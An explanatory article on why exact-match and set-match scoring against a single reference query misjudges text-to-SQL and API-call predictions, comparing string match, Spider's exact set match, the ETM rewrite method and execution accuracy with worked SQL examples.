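# Why exact-match scoring against one reference underestimates correct SQL and API calls

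## The scoring problem and its terms

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into SQL, the query language of most relational databases. In function calling, or tool use, a model reads a request and writes a call to outside software, such as a weather service or a booking system. Most benchmarks for these tasks pair each question with one query or call that an annotator prepared in advance, called the reference (or, in many papers, the gold query). The model's output is called the prediction. A scorer, usually a short program, compares the prediction with the reference and marks the prediction correct or wrong. The leaderboard reports the percentage marked correct.

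Two people who know SQL well will often write different queries for the same question, and both can be right. A scorer that accepts only the annotator's query therefore rejects some correct answers, but one that accepts any roughly similar query would also accept some wrong ones.

### The two tasks

A relational database keeps its data in tables. The list of tables and columns, together with any rules the data must obey, is the schema. Take a bookshop with two tables, `book` and `author`:

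| book.id | title | saleprice | author_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | Night Train | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | Atlas | 15 | NULL |

| author.id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Okafor |
| 2 | Lindt |

Someone wants to know which books cost less than 10. The query is

```sql
SELECT title FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10
```

`SELECT` names the columns to return, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` gives the condition a row has to meet. The result is *Harbour* and *Night Train*. To get the authors' names as well, the query has to combine the two tables, which is the job of `JOIN`:

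```sql
SELECT book.title, author.name
FROM book JOIN author ON book.author_id = author.id
```

This returns *Harbour* with Okafor and *Night Train* with Lindt. *Atlas* doesn't appear because its `author_id` is `NULL`, SQL's mark for a missing value. Comparing `NULL` with anything gives neither true nor false, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. So `WHERE author_id != 1` returns *Night Train* but not *Atlas*, though some readers would expect both.

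This problem occurs in real benchmarks. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) describes a case from Spider, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions over 200 databases. The question is about sculptures that are not in gallery 226. The reference query keeps the rows whose location differs from "Gallery 226" and returns nothing, although the table contains a sculpture whose location is `NULL`. A query that included that sculpture would be another valid reading of the question, but it would not match the reference.

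In function calling, a tool definition takes the place of the schema. It gives the tool's name, a description, and the parameters with their types. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, contains a small example. A user describes a game in which a six comes up 60% of the time and wants the odds of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The model has one tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, with three required parameters: the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The reference is

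```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

which returns about 0.0013. Writing the three named arguments in another order changes nothing. Less obviously, neither does `n=20, k=15, p=0.4`: that call works out the chance of exactly fifteen rolls that are *not* sixes, which is the same event. A scorer that compares argument values one by one would reject it. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, name the difficulty of deciding when a call is valid as one of two reasons why function calling had gone without a standard benchmark.

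### Three standards of correctness

"Correct" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about scoring often slide from one to another without notice.

The strictest meaning is *same text*, where the prediction matches the reference character for character, perhaps after some tidying of spaces and capitals. This is easy to check and unambiguous, but it is a poor measure of whether the query works. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives two queries that look up males over 18 and differ only in the order of their two `WHERE` conditions. Both are correct, but they do not match as strings.

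*Equivalence* repairs that. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database the schema allows. Writing $f(Q, D)$ for the result of running query $Q$ on database $D$, the condition is

$$f(Q_1, D) = f(Q_2, D) \quad \text{for every valid } D.$$

Two queries are not equivalent if their results differ on even one database, which is called a counterexample database. Renggli and colleagues note that deciding whether two queries are equivalent is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every pair of queries. Every automatic scorer therefore relies on some approximation.

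The remaining standard is *answering the user*, which means that the prediction returns what the person wanted to know. Because this definition does not involve the reference, it is the standard that matters to anyone choosing a model and also the hardest to automate. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a judgement that depends on the question, the prediction, the database and a set of acceptance criteria, such as whether duplicate rows or `NULL` values count against a query. Without such criteria, even two careful experts will disagree.

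A pair of queries based on another Spider question shows how far the standards can come apart. The question is about the titles of all books whose sale price equals the lowest in the shop, and the reference is

```sql
SELECT title FROM book ORDER BY saleprice ASC LIMIT 1
```

This sorts the books from the cheapest up and keeps the first row. Suppose a model predicts

```sql
SELECT title FROM book
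WHERE saleprice = (SELECT MIN(saleprice) FROM book)
```

which finds the lowest price and then returns every book at that price. Run both on the bookshop above. The reference returns one title, either *Harbour* or *Night Train*, depending on how the database happens to break the tie. The prediction returns both titles. So the texts differ, and the queries are not equivalent, with the bookshop itself as the counterexample database. Yet the prediction answers the user. The reference is the one that fails, and Renggli and colleagues list it among Spider's wrong references. A model that reproduced the reference letter for letter would pass on text, pass on equivalence, and hand the user one book out of two.

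If the price of *Night Train* rises to 9, both queries return *Harbour*, and someone comparing only the results would see no difference. Equivalence also depends on the schema. If the bookshop's rules required every book to have a price and no two books to share one, the two queries would return the same result on every database the rules allow, so they would be equivalent.

Only one of the two queries in that example was right, but two queries can both be right without being equivalent. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) discusses a question that asks for the id and name of car makers with more than three models. The database has two name columns, one with entries like "Ford" and one with entries like "Ford Motor Company". The reference query returns the short name, and the model's query returns the long one. A human evaluator marked both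 correct, which seems right because the question doesn't specify which name to return.

Much the same standards apply to API calls. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether two calls are equivalent. The model's instructions effectively define equivalent calls as those that use the same tool, have argument values with the same meaning (such as "NYC" and "New York"), and give the user the same result.

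### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct prediction that the scorer marks wrong, and a false positive is a wrong prediction that the scorer marks correct. Here, a prediction is correct if it answers the user's request, whether or not it matches the reference. Both errors can occur in the example of the book with the lowest price. If the reference is flawed and the data contains a tie, the scorer rejects the good query, which is a false negative. If the reference is repaired but the test database has no ties, the scorer accepts the flawed query, which is a false positive.

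Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 70 are right. The scorer rejects 20 of those 70 and accepts 3 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Scorer marks correct | Scorer marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 50 | 20 (false negatives) | 70 |
| Wrong predictions | 3 (false positives) | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The scorer reports 53 correct predictions, 17 below the true count of 70, because it rejected 20 correct predictions and accepted 3 wrong ones. In general, the reported count equals the true count minus the false negatives plus the false positives, so a score underestimates a model only when false negatives outnumber false positives. If the scorer had accepted 20 wrong predictions instead of 3, it would have reported exactly 70 despite misjudging 40 predictions.

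The balance between rejecting right predictions and accepting wrong ones also depends on the quality of the model. The scorer in the table rejects two in seven right predictions and accepts one in ten wrong ones. If a weak model gets only 21 of 100 predictions right, the scorer rejects 6 of those and accepts about 8 of the 79 wrong ones, for a reported score of about 23. It overstates the weak model's score by about 2 points and understates the strong model's by 17, so the reported gap between them is about 30 points when the real gap is 49.

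No single correction to the scores can be fair to every model, because the scoring error rate varies between models. Pourreza and Rafiei took two strong models and checked by hand the queries that the Spider benchmark had marked wrong on its development set. They found that 25% of one model's rejected queries were correct, compared with 87% of the other's.

A scorer that compares text usually rejects a correct prediction because the model wrote an equivalent query in different words. Running both queries and comparing the results mostly avoids this problem, because equivalent queries by definition return the same result on any test database, though ties and row order can still cause mismatches. A correct prediction that fails this test is nearly always *not* equivalent to the reference. Pei and colleagues sort these cases by cause: the prediction has the same logic but a different output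 form, such as another column order; the question has several valid readings; or the reference is wrong. This distinction also explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Renggli and colleagues say that running queries produces mostly false positives, while Pourreza and Rafiei conclude that benchmarks underestimate the models. Renggli and colleagues are referring to how well a test database stands in for equivalence, and they classify the effects of ambiguous questions and faulty references separately, as bad data.

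These errors also harm training, because developers train models on the same comparisons. Zhong and colleagues gave their model a reward of +1 when a query returned the reference's result, −1 when it returned something else and −2 when it was not valid SQL. Under that scheme, every false negative trains the model to avoid a correct query. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), rewards based on running the query have become a major training method since 2025, and many of the strongest systems were trained with them.

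### From string match to execution

The usual account, that the field moved from comparing strings to running the queries, is roughly right. But *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022) traces the comparison of query results back to Zelle and Mooney in 1996, long before the benchmarks that made it standard.

Zhong and colleagues (2017) introduced WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 questions over Wikipedia tables, and scored each model both by exact string match with the reference query and by whether its query returned the same result. The best model scored 48.3% on string match and 59.4% on results. A prediction with the same text as the reference also returns the same result, so the 11-point gap consists of predictions that differ in text but return the same result. Some of these are correct queries that string match rejected (false negatives). Others are wrong queries that happened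 to return the right result on the one table available, and the two totals don't show how many. Zhong and colleagues reported both numbers for this reason.

Several attempts to make text comparison less brittle came between the two methods, as Kalajdjieski, Toshevska and Stojanovska (2020) describe in *Recent Advances in SQL Query Generation*. Researchers first put both queries into a standard form, with columns and tables in a fixed order and uniform aliases. Spider then introduced what is now called exact set match, which splits each query into clauses and compares these as unordered sets. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warned in *Spider* that this could reject correct queries with an unfamiliar structure, and that comparing results could accept wrong ones. They recommended using both, but their first release did not include scores from running the queries. Execution accuracy, the share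 of predictions whose result matches the reference's result, is now the dominant measure for Spider, WikiSQL and the newer BIRD, according to *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026).

When the queries are run, the score no longer depends on the annotator's wording, but it still depends on the annotator's answer, and most public benchmarks keep only one answer per question. Spider did this deliberately. Yu and colleagues knew that some questions have several acceptable queries, but they told all annotators to choose the same pattern whenever there was a choice, because inconsistent labels for similar questions can hinder training. The rule was sensible for training data, but it also left each test question with one accepted answer. The other reason for keeping one answer is the work involved in listing more. Renggli and colleagues would like benchmarks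 to list every valid variant, but they acknowledge that a question can have exponentially many.

New work still scores predictions against one reference. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark covering several SQL dialects, runs the prediction and one reference on the same database and accepts the prediction only if the results match. For API calls, *UniToolCall* (2026) checks the tool's name and arguments against a reference call, first for an exact match after standardising both and then, more loosely, for enough overlapping text.

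## Matching the text or clauses of a query

The scorers in this section compare the text or structure of two queries without running them. They need no data and always give the same result for the same pair of queries. But query equivalence is undecidable in general, so these scorers mark some correct predictions as wrong.

### String match

String match accepts a prediction only if its text is identical to the reference. Deng and colleagues list it as a metric for WikiSQL and for Advising, a set of questions about university courses, and say its typical errors are false negatives. It produces almost no false positives, since a prediction identical to the reference is correct whenever the reference is.

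Suppose the reference looks up Okafor's books under 10 in the bookshop:

```sql
SELECT title FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10 AND author_id = 1
```

A model could write any of these instead:

```sql
select title from book where saleprice < 10 and author_id = 1
SELECT book.title FROM book WHERE book.saleprice < 10 AND book.author_id = 1
SELECT b.title FROM book AS b WHERE b.saleprice < 10 AND b.author_id = 1
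SELECT title FROM book WHERE author_id = 1 AND saleprice < 10
```

All four return *Harbour*, but string match rejects them all. Converting everything to lower case makes the lowercase query match, but it also erases the difference between `'Okafor'` and `'okafor'`, which many databases treat as different values. The other three differ from the reference in table prefixes, an alias (a short name for a table) and the order of the conditions. To ignore those differences, a scorer has to identify the columns, tables and conditions in the text.

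Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, present software that compares a predicted query with the reference, first as raw strings, then as tokens (the individual words and symbols), then as parsed structures, and finally as parsed structures after an optimiser has simplified both queries. A prediction counts as a syntactic match if any of these comparisons succeeds. They describe string match as too restrictive, and they find these comparisons useful mainly for seeing whether models write structurally similar queries.

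### Exact set match, step by step

Exact set match (ESM), the metric that came with Spider, works on the parsed query. Yu and colleagues publish each reference in parsed form next to its text, as a record with a slot for `SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY` and so on. ValueNet4SPARQL's *spider_evaluation.py*, a copy of Spider's scoring script adapted for another project, shows how the comparison goes:

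1. Parse both queries, using the schema to resolve aliases into full table and column names. If the prediction doesn't parse, put an empty query in its place, which matches nothing.
2. Delete the constants, so that `saleprice < 10` becomes just `saleprice <`. Delete the marks for `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates. Where a foreign key links two columns, as `book.author_id` links to `author.id`, replace both with a single standard column.
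3. Compare the two records clause by clause. The `SELECT` columns have to match as a set, each with its function, such as `MAX` or `COUNT`. The `WHERE` conditions have to match as a set, and so do the words that connect them (`AND`, `OR`). `GROUP BY`, `HAVING` and `ORDER BY` have to match too, and either both queries have a `LIMIT` or neither does. If a query combines two others with `UNION`, `INTERSECT` or `EXCEPT`, apply the whole procedure to the parts.
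4. Accept the prediction only if every comparison succeeds and the two queries use the same tables.

The last of the four rejected predictions and the reference both select `title`, use only the table `book`, and connect the conditions `saleprice <` and `author_id =` with `AND`. The order no longer matters, so ESM accepts the prediction. It also accepts the other three, because parsing removes the differences in case, prefix and alias.

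The ValueNet4SPARQL copy of the script rejects some queries that differ from the reference only in order. It compares the `GROUP BY` columns as sets and then checks their order, so `GROUP BY a, b` fails against `GROUP BY b, a`, although the groups are the same. When a `WHERE` condition contains a subquery, the script compares the two subqueries as whole records, so swapping two conditions inside a subquery is enough to cause a mismatch.

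Yu and colleagues deleted the constants because the models of 2018 struggled with query structure, and they argued that a person using such a system would check the values anyway. The best model they tried answered only 12.4% of the test questions correctly on databases it had not seen in training. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) point out in *ETM* that researchers still report Spider results with the checks on values and `DISTINCT` switched off, though current models handle both well enough.

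The same method also produces a finer score, component match, which reports how often a model gets each type of clause right. For the 12.4% model, Yu and colleagues measured 48.8% on `ORDER BY`, 44.5% on `SELECT` and 19.8% on `WHERE`. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted clauses that are right with the share of reference clauses the model found. Component match helps show where a weak model goes wrong, but it has the same problem as ESM as a measure of correctness, because a correct query with different clauses scores badly on several components at once.

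### Correct queries that exact set match rejects

Yu and colleagues expected ESM to fail on unfamiliar structures, and it takes very little to produce one. Someone asks for the highest price in the bookshop. Here are a reference and a prediction:

```sql
SELECT MAX(saleprice) FROM book
SELECT saleprice FROM book ORDER BY saleprice DESC LIMIT 1
```

Both queries return 15. In the parsed records, the reference applies `MAX` to `saleprice` and the prediction selects `saleprice` with no function, so the `SELECT` clauses don't match. The `ORDER BY` clauses don't match either, because the reference has none. ESM therefore marks the prediction wrong, and it would do the same if the two queries were swapped.

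Counting rows gives a smaller difference with the same outcome:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM book
SELECT COUNT(id) FROM book
```

`COUNT(*)` counts rows, and `COUNT(id)` counts the rows in which `id` has a value. Every book has an `id`, so both return 3, but ESM scores them as a mismatch because their arguments differ.

The third pair is probably the most common in practice, because SQL offers two natural ways to use one table as a filter on another. For the titles of Okafor's books, one query collects the author's `id` in a subquery and the other joins the tables:

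```sql
SELECT title FROM book
WHERE author_id IN (SELECT id FROM author WHERE name = 'Okafor')

SELECT title FROM book JOIN author ON book.author_id = author.id
WHERE author.name = 'Okafor'
```

Both return *Harbour*. ESM finds a mismatch in the `WHERE` conditions and another in the tables, since the outer query of the `IN` version uses only `book`. The two queries agree on every valid database because `author.id` is a primary key, the column whose value identifies each row, so each book joins to at most one author and can't appear twice. If the question instead asked which authors have a book under 10, the queries could disagree. If Okafor had two such books, the join would return the name twice and the subquery only once. A scorer therefore can't treat `IN` and `JOIN` as interchangeable without checking the schema, which ESM uses only to resolve names and foreign keys.

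### Wrong queries that exact set match accepts

A comparison this strict should at least never accept a wrong query. Ascoli and colleagues checked by looking for pairs that ESM accepted even though the two queries returned different results. In principle there should be none. They found a good many, because the parsed record leaves things out or the script doesn't compare everything in it. The bookshop has an example of each:

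| Reference | Wrong prediction that ESM accepts | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| `... JOIN author ON book.author_id = author.id` | `... JOIN author ON book.title = author.name` | No rows, because no book has an author's name as its title |
| `SELECT title FROM book ORDER BY saleprice LIMIT 2` | the same query with `LIMIT 1` | One book instead of two |
| `SELECT DISTINCT saleprice FROM book` | `SELECT saleprice FROM book` | The price 8 twice |
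| `WHERE saleprice < 10 AND (author_id = 1 OR author_id = 2)` | the same condition without the brackets | Lindt's books at any price |
| `WHERE saleprice < 10` | `WHERE saleprice < 1000` | All three books |

Only the last row depends on the default settings, and it goes away when a researcher turns on the value check. Even with the `DISTINCT` check on, the script looks for the keyword only inside functions such as `COUNT`, and with the value check on, it still tests only whether a `LIMIT` exists. It never compares join conditions. Yu and colleagues replaced linked columns with a standard one so that a query would pass whichever of two linked columns it grouped by, but Ascoli and colleagues found that the replacement also lets wrong queries through.

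Ascoli and colleagues note that a model learning to do well on ESM is not penalized for writing a random join condition. They suspect that some models tuned on Spider never learned to get these conditions right.

### Rewriting both queries before comparing them

Ascoli and colleagues' metric, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), still compares the structure of queries, but it first rewrites each query into a standard form. It parses the query into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which omits spacing and formatting and has `SELECT` at the top, with branches for the columns, tables and conditions. It then applies rewrite rules that change parts of the tree without changing the query's result. Two queries match if their final trees are the same.

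Take a reference and a prediction that count the cheap books:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM book WHERE saleprice < 10
select count(b.id) from book as b where (b.saleprice < 10)
```

ETM's nine preliminary rules remove surface differences. Here they equalise upper and lower case, replace the alias `b` with the table's name and drop the brackets. The only remaining difference is `COUNT(*)` versus `COUNT(id)`, which one of ETM's 26 further rules covers. Because the schema guarantees that `id` is never `NULL`, this rule converts both counts to the same form. The trees are then identical, so ETM accepts the prediction.

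Sixteen of the 26 rules have a condition of this sort, which distinguishes ETM from a looser comparison. Counting `author_id` instead of `id` over the whole bookshop would give 2 instead of 3, because *Atlas* has no author. The schema allows that `NULL`, so the rule doesn't apply and ETM correctly reports a mismatch.

Another rule needs a unique column. It treats these two endings as the same, provided that no two rows share a value in the column:

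```sql
... WHERE saleprice = (SELECT MIN(saleprice) FROM book)
... ORDER BY saleprice ASC LIMIT 1
```

This is the pair from the question about the cheapest books. ETM doesn't merge the two forms because prices in the bookshop needn't be unique. It would merge them if they used `id` in place of `saleprice`. ETM is right that the two queries aren't equivalent, but the reference in that example was the flawed query, so ETM rejects the better one.

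ETM's rule that treats `MAX(saleprice)` and `ORDER BY saleprice DESC LIMIT 1` as equivalent assumes that the table is not empty. On an empty `book` table, `MAX` returns one row containing `NULL`, while the sorted version returns no rows. Unlike the other two conditions, this one is an assumption about the data, because a schema can declare a column unique or forbid `NULL` in it but normally can't guarantee that a table has rows. The two queries are therefore not strictly equivalent, though users are unlikely to mind the difference.

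### Where the rules themselves go wrong

`NULL` causes more trouble than the published conditions allow for. Add a third author to the bookshop, Marsh, with `id` 3 and no books, and look for authors without a book:

```sql
SELECT id FROM author EXCEPT SELECT author_id FROM book
SELECT id FROM author WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT author_id FROM book)
```

`EXCEPT` removes the results of one query from those of another. The author ids are 1, 2 and 3, and the `author_id` column contains 1, 2 and `NULL`, so the query with `EXCEPT` correctly returns 3. `NOT IN` compares values, so for Marsh the database has to check that 3 differs from 1, 2 and `NULL`. The comparison with `NULL` can't be true, so the whole condition can't be true either, and `WHERE` drops the row. The query with `NOT IN` returns no rows, however many authors have no books.

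ETM has a rule that treats these two forms as the same if the selected column is unique and never `NULL`. The selected column here is `author.id`, which meets both conditions. The `NULL` sits in the other column, `book.author_id`, and the rule has no condition on that one. A second rule equates `NOT IN` with the version that uses a left join, a join that keeps the rows of the left-hand table even when they have no partner:

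```sql
SELECT name FROM author LEFT JOIN book ON author.id = book.author_id
WHERE book.id IS NULL
```

This returns Marsh. Ascoli and colleagues list no condition for that rule. Requiring that the column inside the subquery can't be `NULL` fixes both cases.

At least two more of the published rules fail on the bookshop as it stands. One removes a join that looks unnecessary, so a query for titles from `book` joined to `author` becomes a query on `book` alone. The join drops *Atlas*, which has no author, but the shorter query keeps it. The other rule replaces a filter of the form "price is among the prices of the rows that meet condition X" with "condition X". In a query for books with the same price as *Harbour*, the original filter returns both books priced at 8, while the simplified one returns only *Harbour*. This rule is valid if the column is unique, but the list doesn't include that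 condition.

None of this invalidates the method, because anyone who finds a missing condition can add it, and a list of explicit rules is much easier to correct than the code of the original script. But ETM can accept a wrong query, so the near-zero error rates below call for some caution.

### How large the errors are

Ascoli and colleagues scored eight systems on Spider's development set and, in a second experiment, five on the harder benchmark BIRD. Four of the Spider systems use general models such as GPT-4 with instructions in the prompt, though one, SuperSQL, is a hybrid. The other four are fine-tuned, or trained further, on Spider's training questions. For the error analysis, they turned on the checks for values and `DISTINCT` and examined each metric's mistakes on Spider's evaluation set and BIRD's development set.

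These are the ESM results on the Spider evaluation set for the seven systems that could be run on it. The error rates are shares of all questions, and the last column shows each system's ETM score.

| System | How it works | False negatives | False positives | ESM score | ETM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | prompted, no examples | 17.5% | 2.8% | 43.9% | 58.5% |
| DIN-SQL | prompted, fixed templates | 9.8% | 6.1% | 60.7% | 64.8% |
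| SuperSQL | hybrid, uses similar training questions | 8.2% | 3.2% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| DAIL-SQL | prompted, uses similar training questions | 3.2% | 5.0% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| RASAT | fine-tuned | 4.3% | 4.1% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| CodeS | fine-tuned | 4.0% | 4.7% | 73.7% | 73.2% |
| RESDSQL | fine-tuned | 3.8% | 4.6% | 70.9% | 70.4% |

ETM had no false negatives on Spider and at most 0.1% false positives.

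ESM's 17.5% false negative rate for C3 is a share of all its predictions, only about 58% of which were correct. ESM therefore rejected three in ten of C3's correct queries, compared with about one in eighteen for CodeS.

For the fine-tuned systems, the ESM score can be close to correct even when ESM misjudges many individual questions. With CodeS, ESM wrongly rejected the answers to 4.0% of questions and wrongly accepted the answers to 4.7%. These errors nearly cancel, so CodeS's ESM score is within a point of its ETM score even though ESM misjudged 8.7% of the questions. Comparing only the totals would make ESM seem to work well for such systems. DAIL-SQL's error rates imply an ESM score close to 70%, but its reported score is 66.1%, so its false negative rate, the lowest in its column, may be unreliable.

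False negatives were less common among earlier systems. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, by Zhong, Yu and Klein, reports an average false negative rate of 2.5% for 21 models submitted to Spider's leaderboard by 2020.

The gap is most striking for C3, which scores 79.8% on the development set when the scorer runs the queries and compares results, but 46.9% under ESM. C3 scores 59.8% under ETM, which suggests that ESM's strictness accounts for about 13 of the 33 points, net of the wrong queries ESM accepts. The other 20 points are predictions that returned the right result on the test database although ETM judged them not equivalent to the reference. Whether they should count as correct depends on how much a matching result on one database proves.

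On BIRD, the five systems score between 5.7% and 9.1% under ESM, compared with 22.6% to 36.2% under ETM and 37.4% to 52.1% when the scorer runs the queries. The ESM scores are so low mainly because its parser was written for the kind of SQL in Spider, and the script counts a prediction as wrong when the parser fails. BIRD's queries often use SQL that the parser doesn't support. It can't parse a list of values after `IN`, as in `IN (1, 2, 3)`. It also can't parse a query that selects from a subquery or one with more than one subquery or set operator, and it requires the optional word `AS` before an alias.

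ESM's false negatives on BIRD make up 20.7% to 28.9% of all questions, or about four in five correct predictions for each of the five systems, fine-tuned or not. Its false positives stay under 2% only because it rarely accepts a prediction. ETM's false negatives on BIRD are between 0.8% and 2.7%, which Ascoli and colleagues attribute to rewrite rules not yet added, and its false positives are at most 0.3%.

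I trust these numbers as evidence that ESM rejects a lot of correct SQL, but they make ETM look more accurate than it is. Ascoli and colleagues wrote ETM's rules after studying ESM's false negatives on these two benchmarks, then measured ETM on the same benchmarks. New models that write SQL differently, or a benchmark with other kinds of queries, would produce pairs that the rules don't cover. The count of false positives also leaves out any that nobody noticed, and a `NOT IN` that fails only when a `NULL` is present is easy to miss.

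"Correct" in this study also means equivalent to the reference, given the schema. The car makers' long names would therefore count as wrong here, although a human evaluator accepted them in Pourreza and Rafiei's study. ESM also rejects such predictions, so it probably rejects a larger share of useful answers than the table suggests.

### Scoring the style of the benchmark

False negatives also affect some systems more than others, so no uniform correction could remove the difference. All three fine-tuned systems lose between 3.8% and 4.3% to false negatives, while the systems that have never seen Spider's training questions lose two to four times as much. Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to style. The annotators' rule of always choosing the same query pattern applied to both the training and test questions, so a model trained on the training questions learns the annotators' style along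 with the SQL, including their use of `COUNT(*)`.

General models have habits of their own. Ascoli and colleagues added ETM's rules one at a time to see which of them rescued the most predictions. For C3 and DIN-SQL, the rule that mattered most was the one for `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(id)`, because GPT models tend to write a column name inside the brackets. For the systems that learned from the training set, it was the rule that removes an unnecessary join, since Spider's annotators were themselves inconsistent about when to include one. Models that imitated the annotators imitated the inconsistency too. (This is the same rule that loses *Atlas* when a book has no author, so the rescues are only as good as the assumption that the linking column is never empty.)

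DAIL-SQL and SuperSQL are intermediate cases. Neither relies on fine-tuning alone, but both search the training set for questions similar to the new one and show the model how the annotators answered them. This lowers DAIL-SQL's false-negative rate to the level of the fine-tuned systems, if the figure is right, while SuperSQL's stays at 8.2%.

The choice of metric affects rankings considerably. On the development set, C3 trails CodeS by 3.7 points when scored by execution, 32.5 under ESM and 16.8 under ETM. SuperSQL ranks first by execution but fifth under ESM, where the fine-tuned RESDSQL leads. Moving from ESM to ETM lowers the fine-tuned systems' scores on that set by roughly 3 to 6 points and raises the others' by 1.5 to 13. Some of the fine-tuned systems' loss comes from join conditions and other details that ESM does not check.

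On BIRD the advantage of the house style all but disappears, because a parser that can't read the query rejects it whatever its style.

Researchers have been moving away from ESM since at least November 2020, when Yu and colleagues announced that Spider and two related conversational benchmarks, SParC and CoSQL, would adopt a metric that runs each query on several databases. Ascoli and colleagues nevertheless describe CoSQL as still using ESM. They note that none of the prompted systems they tested appears on CoSQL's leaderboard, although several rank near the top of Spider's, and they hope a fairer metric would bring such systems to CoSQL.

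Nearly all of the systems in their study date from 2023 and 2024, and the models behind them are several generations old. Studies of newer models tend to mention exact matching without using it. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) list it among the standard metrics but score Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and others by execution. Like C3, these models work without fine-tuning or examples from a training set, so ESM would probably also penalise them for writing correct SQL in a style that Spider's annotators didn't use.

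## Running both queries and comparing the results

Execution accuracy (EX) compares the results that the prediction and the reference return on a test database. With $f(Q, D)$ again as the result of running $Q$ on $D$, Dave and colleagues define it as

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(f(\hat{Q}_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{Q}_i$ is the predicted query for question $i$, $Q_i$ is the reference query and $D_i$ is the test database. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two queries return equal results and 0 if they don't.

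The difficulty is in the equals sign. A query result is a table, and there are several reasonable ways to decide whether two tables are the same. In practice a scorer works like this:

1. Run the reference on the test database and keep the rows.
2. Run the prediction on the same database. If it fails or takes too long, mark it wrong.
3. Bring both results into a common form, for example by dropping the column names, sorting the rows or rounding the numbers.
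4. Mark the prediction correct if the two tables now match.

Most papers agree on the formula, but their scripts differ in steps 2 to 4. Renggli and colleagues complain that benchmarks often don't state these rules clearly, so anyone who wants to know them has to read the code.

### The choices behind the equals sign

SQL guarantees no particular row order unless the query contains `ORDER BY`, so a scorer that always requires the same order will reject some correct predictions. But a scorer that ignores order will accept an unsorted list when the user asked for a sorted one. A common compromise, which *UniQL* follows, is to compare the order only if the query contains `ORDER BY`. This affects few questions. Renggli and colleagues counted 24 references in Spider's test set, about 1%, that use `ORDER BY` without `LIMIT`. Even a sorted list can have more than one correct order. If two books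 cost 8, for example, a list sorted by price can put either one first. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) therefore allow tied rows in any order in *ABISS*, a benchmark of ambiguous questions.

Two reasonable queries can return different results when only one removes duplicate rows. In Spider's test set, 151 references (about 7%) use `DISTINCT` to remove duplicates, but Renggli and colleagues found that only a very small fraction of the questions ask for unique results. A query without the keyword is therefore often as reasonable an interpretation of the question as the reference. Comparing results as sets, which count a repeated row once, ignores this difference, but it also accepts a query whose faulty join returns every title 500 times. Comparing them as multisets, which record how often each row occurs, catches the faulty join but also penalises the missing `DISTINCT`.

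Users seldom care about column order, but checking every order is slow for wide results, since ten columns can be arranged in more than three million ways. A scorer could instead compare all the values as one unordered collection, but this would ignore which row and column each value came from. A table of who edited whose book would still match if the editor and author were swapped.

Computed numbers rarely match to the last digit. The average price in the bookshop is 10.333…, and a model may well round it to 10.33. The scorer in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), a system for questions about Chicago's crime records, rounds every number to two decimals before comparing, so these two values match. But this also hides small differences between rates, because 0.0042 and 0.0013 both become 0.00. It can also separate nearly equal numbers, since 2.3349 becomes 2.33 and 2.3351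 becomes 2.34. Accepting any two numbers whose difference is small relative to their size avoids both problems. *BADGER* (2026), which deals with scoring inside companies, gives the example of 1,234,567.89 dollars and 1,234,568 dollars. These still differ after rounding to two decimals but count as equal under a tolerance of one part in a million.

An empty result matches any other empty result. In Spider's test set, 25 reference queries return no rows, so on those questions any query that also returns no rows will pass, even if it is wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer a variant, non-empty execution accuracy, that counts a match only if both results contain rows. However, it gives a correct query no credit when the right answer is an empty result.

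Time limits can also cause a correct but slow query to be scored as wrong, even though it might pass on a faster machine. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a training method tested on BIRD, allows each query 30 seconds, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues count every timeout as wrong. The effect is small for strong models. In tests by Sullutrone and colleagues, errors and timeouts together ended at most 1.5% of the solvable conversations for the four large systems, compared with 4.3% to 15.7% for five smaller ones.

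### What the benchmarks chose

Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider, has 632 tasks based on business databases, and its scoring rules are looser than those of Spider and BIRD. The table shows how it scores result tables, the method it uses whenever a system answers with SQL.

| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row order | counts if the reference has `ORDER BY` | ignored | annotator decides for each question |
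| Duplicate rows | count | ignored | count |
| Column order | ignored | counts | ignored |
| Extra column | wrong | wrong | accepted |
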